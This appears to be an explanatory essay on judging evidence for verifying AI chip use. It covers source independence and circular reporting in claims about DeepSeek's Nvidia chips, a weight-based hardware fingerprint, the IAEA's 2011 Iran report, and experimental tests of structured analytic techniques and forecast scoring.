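A report gets the Admiralty Code's best credibility grade, "confirmed", only if independent sources support it. Two reports are independent if, given the truth, learning that one is wrong doesn't change how likely the other is to be wrong. The definition includes "given the truth" because accurate reports agree anyway, as when two people who have visited a data centre both say that it exists. Suppose a satellite analyst mistakes a cold store for a hall full of AI chips, and a customs officer also reports on the building. The analyst's mistake makes the officer's report less trustworthy if the officer had read the analyst's memo, but not if the officer had never heard of the analyst.

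Two accounts will match if both are true, if one author copied the other, or if the same person invented both, so agreement does not show that they are independent. Different publishers may rely on the same news agency or the same official. Different collection methods are a better sign of independence, since a camera and a customs form rarely fail for the same reason, but a deceiver can make both fail at once. In the alleged Supermicro scheme, the invoices named a buyer in Southeast Asia and the warehouses held dummy servers. An auditor reading the invoices and an inspector counting boxes could both have concluded that the real servers were still there.

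### Why a copy adds nothing

Let H be the hypothesis that someone is training AI in the building in the invented case. If H is true, the probability of seeing both the original newspaper story and the repeat is

P(original and repeat | H) = P(original | H) × P(repeat | original, H)

where the bar means "given". The same formula applies if H is false. Dividing the first result by the second gives the likelihood ratio of the two stories together, which is the original's likelihood ratio multiplied by

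P(repeat | original, H) / P(repeat | original, not H)

A newspaper that simply copies stories is as likely to copy a false one as a true one. If it copies 70% of them, the copy's likelihood ratio is 70 / 70 = 1, so the copy doesn't change the odds any further. If the newspaper had instead investigated on its own, the original story would not affect how likely it was to report the claim, whether the claim was true or false. Its story would then multiply the odds by as much as if it were the only one.

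Treating copies as independent can cause a very large error. Suppose the prior probability of H is 5%, and the original story is three times as likely to appear if H is true as if it is false. That story raises the probability to about 14%. If four other outlets copy it and an analyst multiplies the odds by 3 for each of the five stories, the analyst gets 93%.

Reports can also be partly dependent, and often the analyst doesn't know whether the other newspaper checked anything. Suppose there is an 80% chance that it printed the story without checking, and a 20% chance that it looked for its own witness and would have printed only if it found one. It would find one 90% of the time if H is true and 30% of the time if H is false. The repeat then appears with a probability of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 98% if H is true and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 86% if H is false, so its likelihood ratio is 1.14. If the analyst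 phoned the newspaper and established that it had found a witness, the ratio would rise to 3.

In the invented case, the second newspaper only repeats the first, so items 3 and 4 count as one piece of evidence. If the second newspaper had phoned the same official, its story would add a little evidence by making a misquotation less likely. But if the official was lying or had misread a memo, both stories would still be wrong.

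### What DeepSeek disclosed

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek is a good public test of these ideas because officials, analysts and reporters have all made claims about its chips, often about different things. A company may use chips it rents, or own chips it never uses for the model in question. Whoever holds the chips must declare them, so evidence that DeepSeek used some chips does not show that it had to declare them.

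DeepSeek's own figures describe the compute it used. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained its V3 model on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. The training took 2.788 million GPU hours, or about 57 days on that cluster. The paper states that this total excludes earlier research and experiments.

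The paper released with DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 did not describe the hardware. A later version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that the company used 512 H800s for about 198 hours and then another 80 hours, after preparatory work on older A100 chips. None of these figures is a count of the chips DeepSeek owned.

A letter from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) to the US Commerce Secretary quotes the V3 figure from Nvidia's internal records, but this is probably not separate confirmation. The quoted sentence, "DeepSeek-V3 requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training", appears word for word in the abstract of DeepSeek's paper, and another phrase the letter quotes from the records is in the paper's introduction. Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek, so they may have known the figure at first hand, but whoever wrote the record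 almost certainly copied it from the paper.

This is circular reporting, because a congressional investigation presented as its own finding a claim that a company had made about itself a year earlier. Identical wording is one of the best signs of circular reporting, since people writing independently are unlikely to choose the same words.

### The 50,000 chips

In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. At the end of that month, SemiAnalysis published *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), which estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips and warned that this was not the same as 50,000 H100s. Hopper is the generation of Nvidia chips that includes the H100, the H800 and the much slower H20.

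heise's *DeepSeek* suggests that Wang may have confused the two names. It gives SemiAnalysis's breakdown as 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, plus 10,000 A100s from the previous generation. An H800 computes as fast as an H100, but an H20 has only about 15% of the speed. The 50,000 Hopper chips therefore come to about 24,500 H100-equivalents, roughly half of what Wang's version implies.

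SemiAnalysis had been writing about DeepSeek for months, so Wang's figure may well have come from its reporting. Nobody has established this, but two separate counts would be unlikely to both arrive at 50,000. An analyst should count them as one claim and use the more careful version.

The claim also changed as others repeated it. Patel and colleagues had written that DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund it grew out of, which also used them for trading. *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed*, in Tom's Hardware, replaced "access to" with "has a fleet of". The total of 60,000 in heise is the same estimate with the A100s added, not a second, higher one.

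Patel and colleagues refer readers to SemiAnalysis's private model for the details and do not say who counted the chips. Their estimate is still compatible with DeepSeek's papers, because a company can easily hold 20 times as many chips as it uses in one training run.

### Reports of Blackwell chips

Blackwell is Nvidia's chip generation after Hopper, and American rules bar its export to China without a licence. In December 2025 The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model on several thousand smuggled Blackwells. It cited six people with knowledge of the matter, who said smugglers had installed the chips in countries allowed to buy them, then taken the servers apart and shipped the pieces to China.

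Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) repeated the story and named its origin in the headline. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports* also repeated it and added Nvidia's response. The three articles have one origin. Even the six people may not be six independent sources, since some could have heard the story from others. Nvidia's response adds as little evidence as its earlier denials, because it only comments on how plausible the scheme sounded.

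Two months later, a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) describes this as confirmation by the US government. The statement would be confirmation if the government had learned of the chips separately, for example from an intercepted message, but the official refused to say how the government knew. The government may have spoken to the same people as The Information, and some of those people may have been officials who had read the same intelligence. The Inner Mongolia location is a new detail, which is weak evidence that the government had a separate source.

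Reports seemed to conflict when the model, V4, was released in April 2026. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips* relays a Huawei statement, reported by Reuters, that Huawei chips had done part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version. DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used Nvidia chips. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) concluded that it had, but that the company was limited to old Hoppers. ChinaTalk evidently did not copy the American official, since it disagreed with the official about which chips were used, but it cites nobody who had seen the chips.

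A transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's meeting with investors leaked in July. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) reports that Liang described an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwells. Liang should know, but a founder raising money has a reason to make his chip supply sound ample. Cunningham thinks these chips could serve DeepSeek's current users and handle much of the later stages of training, but finds no proof that they did the expensive initial stage. Huawei's statement can therefore be true even if V4's training began on Nvidia hardware.

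### A fingerprint in the model

The best evidence about V4 came in November 2026, when Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* examined the model's published weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. Before training, software fills a model with random-looking numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A chip divides this job among its processor cores, so the order of the numbers depends on how many cores it has. The Hopper chips used for training have 132 cores, while Blackwells have 148 or 152.

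Training changes most of the numbers but leaves some almost unchanged, such as those for words the model never encountered. Unemployment Labs tried different seeds and core counts until one combination reproduced the pattern that remained. V3 matched Hopper, V4-Flash matched a 148-core Blackwell, and the larger V4-Pro matched a 152-core Blackwell. The method also correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had named it.

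An AMD chip set up in an unusual way can produce the same layout. *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) explains how the researchers ruled this out for V4-Flash. They found 377 values on which Nvidia and AMD chips would differ, and the published weights matched Nvidia on 363 of them and AMD on none. They consider AMD very unlikely for V4-Pro but have not ruled it out.

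The Blackwell pattern in the file DeepSeek published is independent of the earlier reports. An informant may lie and an official may misread an intercept, but neither could have put the pattern there. The reports may have prompted Unemployment Labs to look for it, but anyone can download the weights and repeat the search.

The fingerprint establishes less than the officials and reporters alleged. It shows which chips created the starting numbers, but DeepSeek could have done the training on others, although that would be odd. It also doesn't show where the chips were. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American officials worried in June that Chinese companies had acquired Blackwells through overseas subsidiaries. DeepSeek could also have rented them abroad. Smuggled chips would leave the same fingerprint as chips obtained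 in either of these ways, so the fingerprint's likelihood ratio between smuggling and renting is about 1.

The method may also become less useful now that it is public. A developer that wanted to hide which chips it trained on could generate its starting numbers on an old Hopper and train on other chips. The American official had predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs of the chips it had used, but if it tried, it missed this one.

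| Claim | Who first saw the fact | What it is about | Who repeated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training V3 took 2.788 million H800 GPU hours | DeepSeek's staff | Chip time used | Nvidia's records, then the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party |
| About 50,000 Hopper chips | Unknown | Chips DeepSeek could use, shared with High-Flyer | heise, Tom's Hardware and probably Wang |
| Several thousand smuggled Blackwells | Unknown, through six unnamed people | Chips held in China and used | Bloomberg, Tom's Hardware |
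| Blackwells trained V4, probably in Inner Mongolia | Unknown, through one official | Chips used, and where | Possibly the same origin as the row above |
| About 16,000 Huawei chips | Liang | Chips allocated | Readers of the leaked transcript |
| Blackwells created V4's starting numbers | Unemployment Labs | Chips used | Owen and other press |

DeepSeek very probably used Blackwells for V4. Whether they were in China, who owned them and how many DeepSeek holds in total remain unresolved.

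Even the size of the V4 cluster is uncertain. Unemployment Labs' central estimate is that training V4-Pro took 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips, within a range of 750 to 6,000. This fits The Information's "several thousand", but a range that wide would fit many other figures too. At about 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, the central estimate is 5,000 to 6,300 H100-equivalents. Under an agreement with a threshold of 10,000, DeepSeek might not have had to declare the cluster that trained one of China's leading models, unless inspectors counted it together with the company's other chips.

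### Iran and the argument from consistency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had to judge a much larger file in November 2011, when it reported on signs that Iran had worked on a nuclear weapon. The file centred on more than a thousand pages of letters, drawings and presentations that a member state had supplied. More than ten states had given the IAEA other material, including procurement and travel records. The IAEA itself had added interviews, satellite images and statements by Iran.

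The report described this information as credible overall, on the grounds that it came from "a wide variety of independent sources" and was consistent in its technical content, its dates, and the people and organisations it named.

Robert Kelley, a former IAEA inspector, objected that hundreds of pages seemed to come from a single laptop of unknown origin, reportedly supplied by a Western intelligence agency. Seymour Hersh reported Kelley's criticism in *The New Yorker* that month. If Kelley was right, consistency within those pages proved little, because a competent forger would have made the names and dates match. Agreement between states' reports would also prove little if their intelligence services had shared the same documents before each state wrote to the IAEA.

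The IAEA's report already contains its reply to this objection. The inspectors had asked the state that supplied the documents how it had checked them forensically and what its underlying sources were. They had also interviewed a leading member of the smuggling network that sold nuclear technology to Iran, who knew what the network had sold without relying on the laptop. Iran had accepted that some of the information was accurate, but insisted that the work had civilian or conventional military purposes.

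The reply is convincing for some of the claims. Iran's admissions are good evidence that certain people and experiments were real, but a forger could have built a false story around them, so the admissions don't establish that the purpose was a bomb. The report cites information from two member states about computer modelling of a nuclear device in 2008 and 2009, but a reader can't tell whether the two learned of it separately. Calling the whole file "credible" hides these differences.

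In December 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear weapon until the end of 2003, and that some activities continued afterwards. This agrees with the main finding of 2011, but the IAEA based its 2015 conclusion partly on the same documents, so the agreement is not independent evidence that they were genuine.

### Who first saw the fact, and how

For each item of evidence, the analyst should ask who first saw the fact, and how. In the invented case, somebody in the state's government may have been inside the building. The shell company's agent filled in the customs form. Both newspaper stories rely on the same official, and the power estimate relies on a photograph. The five items therefore have at most four origins.

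There may be fewer independent reports than this. If the official's only source was the verification body's power estimate, items 3, 4 and 5 would all depend on the same photograph. The body's analysts could also have chosen their range of 25 to 40 MW after seeing the import record, in which case the estimate would partly repeat the record. To prevent this, the analysts should write down their estimate before seeing the rest of the file.

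Governments will often refuse to name the person who made the original observation. The verification body can still ask each government whether it obtained the information itself or received it from another government, a question it can answer without exposing an informant. If a government won't answer, and its report matches one already on file, the body should give the new report a likelihood ratio close to 1.

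## Structured techniques for comparing explanations, and their measured accuracy

The verification body in the invented case has four items of evidence, counting the two newspaper stories as one report, and four explanations for the building. An inspector who suspects a hidden AI cluster can make every item fit. The state would lie about the building, the shell company would supply the chips, the official would know about the cluster, and the cluster would need the power. An inspector who accepts the state's account has to dismiss only the claim of one unnamed official.

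Structured analytic techniques are set procedures for making an analyst's reasoning explicit and less biased. They mainly aim to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and rely on evidence that supports an explanation one already favours. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), published by the CIA, says that analysts usually pick the answer that seems most likely, check whether the evidence fits it, and look no further if it does. They may never notice that most of the same evidence fits other answers equally well.

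### How the techniques became standard

The CIA had cause to worry about its analysts' reasoning before its best-known failures. Douglas MacEachin, who ran its analysis from 1993 to 1996, spent weekends reading papers it had already issued. He found that about a third of the papers meant to help policymakers had no discernible argument for their judgements and another third had a flawed one, according to Jack Davis's introduction to Heuer's book.

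*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) explains that structured techniques remained largely optional until two later failures. American agencies did not prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001, and before the 2003 invasion of Iraq they wrongly judged that Iraq possessed banned weapons, partly because they mistook aluminium tubes for parts of uranium centrifuges. In 2004, Congress passed a law requiring agencies to use structured techniques, and most training programmes for analysts began to teach them. Britain made similar reforms.

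Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) is one of the best-known techniques. Analysts score each piece of evidence against several explanations and favour the one with the least evidence against it. In a 2009 handbook, the US government called ACH highly effective for absorbing large amounts of data, but Mandel and colleagues point out that the handbook cites no evidence for this. They argue that agencies adopted most structured techniques because these looked sensible and seemed better than nothing.

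### The eight steps of ACH

Heuer sets out the procedure in eight steps:

1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with a group of people who have different perspectives.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each one. Include assumptions, and anything that ought to be visible if a hypothesis were true but isn't.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Work along each row, marking how consistent that item is with each hypothesis.
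4. Reword or merge hypotheses where necessary, and delete evidence that does not help to tell them apart.
5. Work down each column and rank the hypotheses. The one with the least evidence against it is probably the most likely.
6. Ask how the ranking would change if the few decisive items were wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the leading one.
8. Name future events that would suggest the judgement is wrong.

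Step 3 of ACH differs most from ordinary practice. Analysts take one item of evidence and go through the hypotheses, rather than taking one hypothesis and going through the evidence for it. This is supposed to show how diagnostic the item is, meaning how much it helps to tell the hypotheses apart. Heuer compares undiagnostic evidence to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but does little to help a doctor identify the illness.

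Analysts now usually learn a numerical version. They score each cell from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent), with 0 for neutral or irrelevant evidence, then add up only the negative scores for each hypothesis.

### The matrix for the building

Here is one reasonable way to fill in the matrix for the invented case. It leaves out item 4, the repeated newspaper story.

| Evidence | A: undeclared AI cluster | B: cryptocurrency mine | C: ordinary data centre | D: AI cluster below the threshold |
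|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The state says it is a mine | 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 2. A shell company imported AI chips | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3. An unnamed official says AI is being trained there | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 5. The cooling equipment implies 25 to 40 MW | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Sum of negative scores** | **0** | **−1** | **−2** | **−1** |

The state's claim fits poorly only with C and D, because under either one the state would have little reason to mention a mine. The official's claim counts only mildly against B and C, because nobody knows whether the official has been inside.

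The satellite estimate of 25 to 40 MW has no effect on the totals, because a hidden AI cluster, a mine and an ordinary data centre could all draw that much power. An AI cluster below the threshold fits the estimate less well, but not badly enough for a negative score. The analyst would therefore delete the estimate at step 4, even though it took more technical skill to produce than any other item. It was still useful earlier, because it showed that the building was worth investigating. An estimate of 2 MW would have ruled out A, since 10,000 H100-equivalents need several times that much power.

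A ranks first because it is the only hypothesis with no evidence against it. But in step 6, the inspectors find that this result is fragile, because A and B tie at zero if they remove the official's claim. That claim is the only item that separates a treaty violation from a legal mine, and it received only an F3 under the Admiralty Code.

The matrix is more useful for showing the inspectors what to look for next. They need evidence that would be likely under A and unlikely under B, or the reverse. For example, a long row of backup generators would count against a mine, while records of coins the operator had earned would count against an AI cluster. For step 8, the inspectors could note that a miner has a reason to switch off when the coin's price falls or electricity becomes expensive, so a load that never changed would make the state's account less likely.

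### Objections to the scoring

Adding up only the evidence against each hypothesis can make the better-supported one lose. Mandel and colleagues give an example with five items of evidence and two hypotheses, here called P and Q:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Sum of negative scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

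Four items strongly support P and one counts strongly against it. Q has almost no support, but it ranks above P because the evidence against Q is weaker. Suppose each of the first four items is three times as probable if P is true as if Q is true, and the fifth is three times as probable if Q is true. If the items are independent, all five together favour P by 27 to 1.

Heuer discounts supporting evidence because it may fit other hypotheses too. He takes from the scientific method the principle of trying to disprove hypotheses instead of confirming them. Mandel and colleagues reply that this principle suits universal claims such as "all swans are white", which a single black swan disproves. Few claims about one building are of this kind. Heuer is right that evidence which fits two hypotheses equally well should not count, but that is no reason to ignore evidence which fits one of them much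 better.

The scoring rule also favours hypotheses that involve deception. A state that was good at hiding an AI cluster would provide a plausible cover story and leave little evidence against A, so A could score near zero for almost any large building with a heavy power load. Heuer warns analysts not to reject deception merely because they see no sign of it. That is sensible advice for deciding which hypotheses to keep, but it is dangerous when the hypothesis with the least evidence against it wins.

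ACH also has no step for base rates (how common each kind of building is). Suppose mines outnumber undeclared AI clusters by 20 to 1 among similar buildings, and the official's claim is three times as likely if the building is an AI cluster as if it is a mine. The building would still be nearly seven times as likely to be a mine, yet A leads in the matrix. An analyst could add a row for the base rate, but a score between −2 and 2 can't represent a ratio of 20 to 1.

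ACH also does not define "consistent". Mandel and colleagues note that it could mean how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, how probable the hypothesis is given the evidence, or just how well the two seem to match. In the matrix above, the state's claim scores 1 under A because a state hiding an AI cluster would probably call it a mine. An analyst who went by how well the two seem to match might instead enter −2, reasoning that "it is a mine" contradicts "it is an AI cluster". A would then drop from first place to joint last.

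Heuer's remedy, which he offers only as an optional refinement, is to write in each cell the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true. This gives the cell a definite meaning and makes the likelihood ratio easy to calculate.

Even analysts who agree on what "consistent" means may disagree about when to use −2 instead of −1. In another example from Mandel and colleagues, three analysts agree that five items count weakly against P, which gives it a total of −5, and that three items count more strongly against Q. An analyst who readily enters −2 gives Q a total of −6, so P wins. One who enters −2 twice and −1 once gets a tie, and one who never enters −2 gives Q a total of −3, so Q wins. (The paper mistakenly swaps the first and last results.)

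ACH also lacks a step for checking whether two items have the same origin. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) describes an experiment in which people using ACH scored two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent. Making the overlap more obvious strengthened this tendency. In the invented case, an analyst who gave the second newspaper story its own row would lower B to −2, which would rank the mine behind a below-threshold AI cluster.

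### The case for keeping the matrix

Heuer anticipates some of these objections. He calls the ranking by negative scores rough, because some evidence matters more than the rest, and he insists that analysts must make the decision themselves rather than take it from the matrix. He advises analysts who disagree with the result to look for the missing factor and add it. On this view, ACH is valuable because it makes analysts consider every explanation and leaves an audit trail that others can check.

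Heuer uses India's 1998 nuclear tests as an example. American intelligence had reported no indication that India would test in the near term. He argues that analysts using ACH would have listed the hypothesis that India was planning a test and hiding the preparations, and would then have had to ask whether they could expect to see any sign of it. This is plausible, but the missing hypothesis is easy to name after the event, and an analyst in early 1998 might have listed it and still ranked it last.

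The audit trail could be more valuable to an international inspectorate than to a national agency, because governments that distrust each other would have to agree on whether to inspect. If one government scores the state's claim as 1 under A and another scores it as −2, they can see that they disagree about what a lying state would say rather than about the satellite image.

But Heuer also calls ACH a proven process and says it improves the odds of getting the right answer. Experiments can test whether it does.

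### Tests on intelligence analysts

*Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (Federation of American Scientists, 2006) describes a paper from 2000 in which Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, compared ACH with less formal approaches and found that ACH had a significant advantage.

Later results were less encouraging. In 2008 Lehner and colleagues gave 24 people evidence in stages, so that it first favoured one hypothesis and later supported a rival. They measured confirmation bias by checking whether people who were confident in the first hypothesis also thought the later evidence supported it. ACH reduced this bias in people with no experience of analysis but not in experienced analysts, who showed less of it to begin with. It did not make either group more willing to change their minds. None of these findings is secure, because the 24 people were divided among four conditions.

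Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami ran a larger test with 50 British intelligence analysts, who had an average of 14 months' experience. They randomly assigned half to use ACH after a half-day training session. The other half worked however they liked and had the training afterwards.

The task was to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The analysts knew what share of the population each tribe made up, and how common each of 12 features was in each tribe. For example, 90% of the Conda were under 40, compared with 10% of the Acanda. They also knew which features the man had. This was enough to calculate the correct probabilities, on the assumption that the features were independent within each tribe:

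| Tribe | Share of the population | Correct probability for the captured man | Probability if an analyst ignores tribe size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% | 36% |
| Bango | 20% | 15% | 16% |
| Conda | 30% | 46% | 33% |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% | 15% |

The last column follows from the same data. An analyst who used all 12 features perfectly but forgot the size of the tribes would choose the Acanda, the least likely tribe.

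The analysts who used ACH missed the correct probabilities by 26 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for those who did not. Random numbers would have missed by 33. The difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that ACH made analysts less accurate, but it gives no sign of the improvement Heuer promised. ACH users were also no better at ranking the tribes from most to least likely, which the technique is meant to help with.

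The man could belong to only one tribe, so each participant's four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but they added up to an average of 177% in the group that used ACH and 154% in the group that didn't.

ACH did help analysts judge which evidence was useful. After giving their probabilities, the analysts rated how useful each feature was for identifying the tribe. These ratings correlated with the features' real usefulness at 0.68 with ACH and only 0.17 without it. Going through the evidence row by row therefore seems to teach people which items matter. But among ACH users, those who rated the features best were hardly more accurate about the tribe. Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule for adding up the scores was too crude to make use of what the analysts had learned.

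*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined the same analysts' written work, which gives some support to the claim that ACH makes analysis more complete. With ACH, 23 of 25 analysts listed all 12 features, compared with 17 of 25 without it. But only 3 ACH users took the size of the tribes into account, compared with 13 of the others. The base-rate objection therefore describes a mistake that people make in practice, and the mistake was serious in this task.

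Only 5 of the 25 ACH users followed the scoring rule and relied solely on inconsistent evidence, while 19 also counted evidence in favour. Nine reached final conclusions that did not match their own analysis, a mistake made by none of the 16 untrained analysts whose work could be checked for it. About a third of each group chose the correct tribe.

Without any prompting, 16 of the untrained analysts drew a matrix and most used some kind of scoring. The experiment therefore compared ACH with methods that analysts had devised themselves, and it can't show how analysts would perform with no structure at all.

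### Tests with uncertain evidence

Inspectors would rarely have percentages as exact as those in the tribe task. Karvetski and Mandel used vaguer evidence when they asked 227 Canadian university graduates to judge whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. Each of the six cases had a background check, which might find it "likely" that the suspect was in a gang, and claims from two informants, graded with the Admiralty Code. About half of the participants used ACH.

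Before starting, the participants said how likely they thought a claim with each grade was to be true. Their average was 83% for A1 and 59% for C3, almost the same as the 60% that Samet's captains had given C3 in the 1970s. Their average for F3 was only 44%, as if an F counted against the source.

The researchers had no correct answers to compare the judgements with, so they tested whether people were consistent. The cases came in mirror-image pairs, with the gang member and the street artist swapped. A consistent person would swap the two probabilities as well. ACH users deviated from this by 22 percentage points on average and the others by 18, a difference just short of statistical significance. Both groups gave pairs of probabilities that added up to more than 100%, and both stayed much closer to 50% than their own readings of the evidence implied.

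ACH users also gave weight to claims they thought had a 50% chance of being true, which should not favour either hypothesis. These claims shifted the scores in the matrix about a third as far as claims the participants were certain of. An inspector who thought the unnamed official's story was equally likely to be true or false might therefore still score it in favour of A, and in the matrix above that one row decides the result.

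Other experiments have tested whether ACH reduces confirmation bias. Whitesmith (2019) found that it did not, and that the order in which evidence arrived still influenced people who used it. Maegherman and colleagues (2020) gave 191 law students a criminal case. Those trained in ACH chose questions and judged the suspect's guilt much as the others did, and only about a third of them used the matrix.

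The layout of the matrix may be part of the problem. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, gave 161 staff and students at a British university a set of evidence already marked as consistent or inconsistent with two hypotheses. With the hypotheses in columns, as in ACH, 62% chose the answer that indicated they were counting only the evidence in favour, compared with 67% when the evidence was in a plain paragraph and 39% when the hypotheses were in rows. This is a single result from a group of mostly 20-year-old students, but an inspectorate could easily put the hypotheses in rows.

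A second experiment in the same paper raises the question of how much analysts need ACH. Of 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets, 66% weighed the evidence for and against each hypothesis, and only 19% relied solely on evidence in favour. However, these participants had no stake in the answer, and an inspector who has spent a year arguing that a building hides an AI cluster may find it harder to be even-handed.

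### How far the results apply to inspectors

Most participants in these experiments were students, members of the public or early-career analysts. They worked alone on invented puzzles for a few hours at most. An inspectorate would have teams working on one building for months, and a mistake could cause a diplomatic crisis.

The biggest gap in this evidence is that the tribe, graffiti and layout experiments gave people the hypotheses. An inspectorate might go wrong because nobody thought of the right hypothesis, which step 1 of ACH is supposed to prevent. The closest thing to a test of that step involved 27 junior engineers. Those who used ACH did not consistently come up with more hypotheses than those who used two other techniques, but the sample was tiny, and some of the people they were compared with may have used ACH too.

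Mandel and colleagues argue that a technique that fails on a tidy problem is unlikely to succeed on a messy one. This is persuasive for the scoring, because vague evidence makes the scores even more arbitrary, but less so for listing hypotheses, which matters most when nobody has supplied a list. An inspectorate could therefore reasonably use the matrix as a checklist and a record without totalling the scores.

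### Devil's advocates and key assumptions

Two simpler techniques are also meant to challenge a favoured view. In devil's advocacy, a manager assigns someone to argue against the team's conclusion. If the inspectors believed A, the devil's advocate would argue that the building was a mine and ask why nobody had requested the operator's earnings records. Colleagues may not take these objections seriously, though, because they know the person was assigned to make them.

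A key-assumptions check lists what must be true for the conclusion to hold and what would follow if each assumption were false. MacEachin promoted a similar method at the CIA, and step 6 of ACH is partly a check of this kind. In the invented case, the list would include that the imported chips went to this building and that the cooling equipment is in use. The inspectors have no direct evidence that the chips went there.

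We shouldn't assume that either technique works because it sounds sensible, since ACH sounded sensible too. Mandel and colleagues wrote in 2018 that there had been little effort to test structured techniques in general. Both techniques at least require few resources, and an inspector can use them without converting evidence into doubtful scores.

### Correcting and averaging judgements

In the tribe experiment, the researchers applied the most effective methods after the analysts had finished. They first corrected sets of probabilities that did not add up to 100%. Suppose an inspector gives A 30%, B 60%, C 20% and D 10%, a total of 120%. Subtracting 5 points from each gives 25%, 55%, 15% and 5%. This kind of correction reduced the analysts' average error from 23 percentage points to 15. Dividing each probability by the total instead, which is even simpler, reduced it to 13.

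The researchers then averaged the corrected probabilities of all 50 analysts, which reduced the error to 9 points. Together, the two steps removed 61% of the original error. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first few analysts. Adding a second analyst made a significant difference, as did adding a third, but adding a fourth or fifth did not.

These gains are less impressive than they look. Simply giving each tribe 25% would have produced an error of 13 to 14 points, about the same as a typical analyst's after correction. Averaging random numbers also reduced their error by about as much as averaging the analysts' judgements did, because the average of many random answers approaches 25% for each tribe. But the analysts' average had a smaller error, 9 points. It also came closer to the correct order of the tribes as more analysts were added, which did not happen with random numbers.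 Averaging therefore combined some real knowledge from the analysts as well as cancelling noise.

An inspectorate could easily ask three people for separate written probabilities, adjust each person's to add up to 100%, and average the results. The three should write theirs down before discussing the case, because people who have persuaded each other are likely to share the same mistakes. Even then, averaging can't correct an error that all three took from the same faulty estimate.

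Training in probability can help too. In a 2015 study that Karvetski and Mandel describe, Mandel asked intelligence analysts to judge the probabilities of two alternatives and then choose one. In all eight problems, 53% chose the alternative they had rated more probable. After brief training in drawing trees that divide a population into groups, 83% did. The trees work like the example of 100 buildings, 5 of which house hidden AI clusters, and they make the base rate hard to forget. The figures measure only whether the analysts' choices matched their own probabilities, so they don't show whether those probabilities were right.

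### Keeping score

Analysts can also forecast with numerical probabilities and later check how accurate they were. American intelligence agencies have tried this with a classified prediction market, in which analysts bet on future events. Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared the market's forecasts with those in ordinary intelligence reports on the same questions and found that its probabilities were 11 percentage points closer to what happened.

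Mandel (2019) challenged this result in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is ...*. The reports did not give a probability for each question, so five other analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. These analysts had made their own forecasts before reading each report, and their estimates correlated strongly with those forecasts. The original study may therefore have measured the readers' opinions as much as the reports.

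Mandel also compared the accuracy of each set of forecasts using the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. Lower scores are better:

| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| The five readers' own forecasts, before reading the report | 0.194 |
| The readers' first estimate of what the report implied | 0.252 |
| The readers' own forecasts, after reading the report | 0.150 |

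Working alone, the readers were about as accurate as the market. After reading the reports they did slightly better, although newer information may have helped them. This suggests that the reports contained useful knowledge that was hard to turn into a probability, but it does not show that markets fail. Mandel recommends a fairer test, in which some analysts would answer questions in the conventional way and others would answer the same questions on the market.

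An inspectorate has good reason to ask for numerical probabilities whether or not it runs a prediction market, because it cannot score forecasts without them. Inspectors could forecast whether a data centre will start operating by a certain date, or whether a shipment will arrive at its declared destination. Such questions would produce many more results to check forecasts against than challenge inspections would.

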